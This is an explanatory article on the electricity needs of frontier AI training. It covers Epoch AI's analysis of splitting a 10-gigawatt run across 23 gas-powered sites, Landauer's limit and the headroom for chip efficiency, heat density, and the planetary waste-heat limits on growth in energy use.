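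A developer can also train one model at several sites, each small enough for its local grid to supply. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area. Epoch AI worked out how a 10-gigawatt run might be split among 23 sites near existing gas plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometre fibre network would connect the data centres.

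Every site holds a copy of the model and processes its share of each batch before the sites exchange results. The example model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, in about 1.8 million batches of 1.1 billion tokens each. To finish in 100 days, the sites have to process a batch every 4.8 seconds.

Exchanging the results takes about 0.22 seconds per batch. Even if the chips were idle during each exchange, the run would take only about five days longer. The links would need to carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the $90 billion cost of the buildings.

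Companies still prefer single large sites. A network of sites has more points of failure, needs permits from many authorities, and might not suit a future training method that requires more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to split runs only when they can't get enough power in one place. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Microsoft and Google are already building gigawatt-scale sites that they can link together.

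Splitting a run means the developer doesn't have to find 10 gigawatts in one place, but it still needs 10 gigawatts in total. The 23 sites would need at least as many transformers as one large site. The largest of the spare gas plants in the example produces only 2 percent of what it could in a year because it runs when local demand peaks, which is when the grid most needs it. Epoch AI accepts that these particular plants are unlikely to be available, and uses them to show that power exists in many smaller amounts.

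Power will probably continue to delay large training runs in the late 2020s but not stop them, because developers can pay far more for electricity than most other users and have several ways to get it. Even so, power probably won't be plentiful. Faster connections would let companies switch on more chips, and developers would probably soon use the extra power because larger training runs still improve models.

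### The least energy a computation needs

In the long run, physics limits how far more efficient chips can reduce the need for power. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. A bit can be 0 or 1 before a computer erases it but has only one possible value afterwards. The physical disorder that the bit loses must leave as heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules for each bit erased.

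An H100 running at its peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second and its rated 700 watts uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, or 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. An operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller. If it erases a thousand, which is a rough assumption, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum.

Ordinary chips will stop becoming more efficient long before they reach Landauer's limit, because each switch needs enough energy to work reliably despite random thermal motion, and the wires between switches use energy too. A 2023 study that EPRI cites estimates that processors of the present kind could become between 50 and 1,000 times more efficient, with a median of 200. At 40 percent a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years. The efficiency of computers doubled every 1.6 years between 1950 and 2000, but has doubled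 only every 2.6 years since.

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, 3.3 years of growth would cancel even a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency. A 250-million-fold gain would offset only 12 years of growth, and it would require each operation to use no more energy than Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase a single bit. In principle a computer could avoid this limit by never erasing anything, but today's AI chips do not work that way.

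Chips also have to get rid of their heat. In a comment on *The Kelvin Limit*, Matt Klusas describes a 2003 paper that calculated the heat from switches packed as tightly as physics allows, each using the least possible energy. They would release 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimetre, about a thousand times as much as the same area of the sun's surface. Even with switches that efficient, designers would have to space them out or run them more slowly.

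### Waste heat and the planet

All the electricity a data centre uses eventually becomes heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. Fossil fuels and nuclear power add heat that would not otherwise have reached the surface, whereas solar panels mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. In a paper discussed in *The Kelvin Limit*, Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith calculate that, at a growth rate of 0.15 a year, such added heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C in 67 years. AI's electricity use has grown at roughly that rate over the past five years.

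In their model, the time to reach the limit is t = k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use can grow before then. Here k is about 10, which allows growth by a factor of about 22,000. The blog uses data centres' energy use as the starting point, but the numbers don't fit. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, and 22,000 times that is only about 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. By the same simple heat balance, that much energy use would warm the surface by less than 1 °C.

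The factor does fit the energy humanity uses for all purposes, so the 67 years apply only if all human energy use starts growing as fast as AI's. If data centres alone grew at that rate, they would take a little over a century to reach the limit. The planet would become uninhabitable well before its surface reached 100 °C.

If the largest training run needed 10 gigawatts in 2030 and its power then doubled every year, by about 2039 it would need as much electricity as the whole world uses today. Growth in the power of training runs would have to slow well before then.
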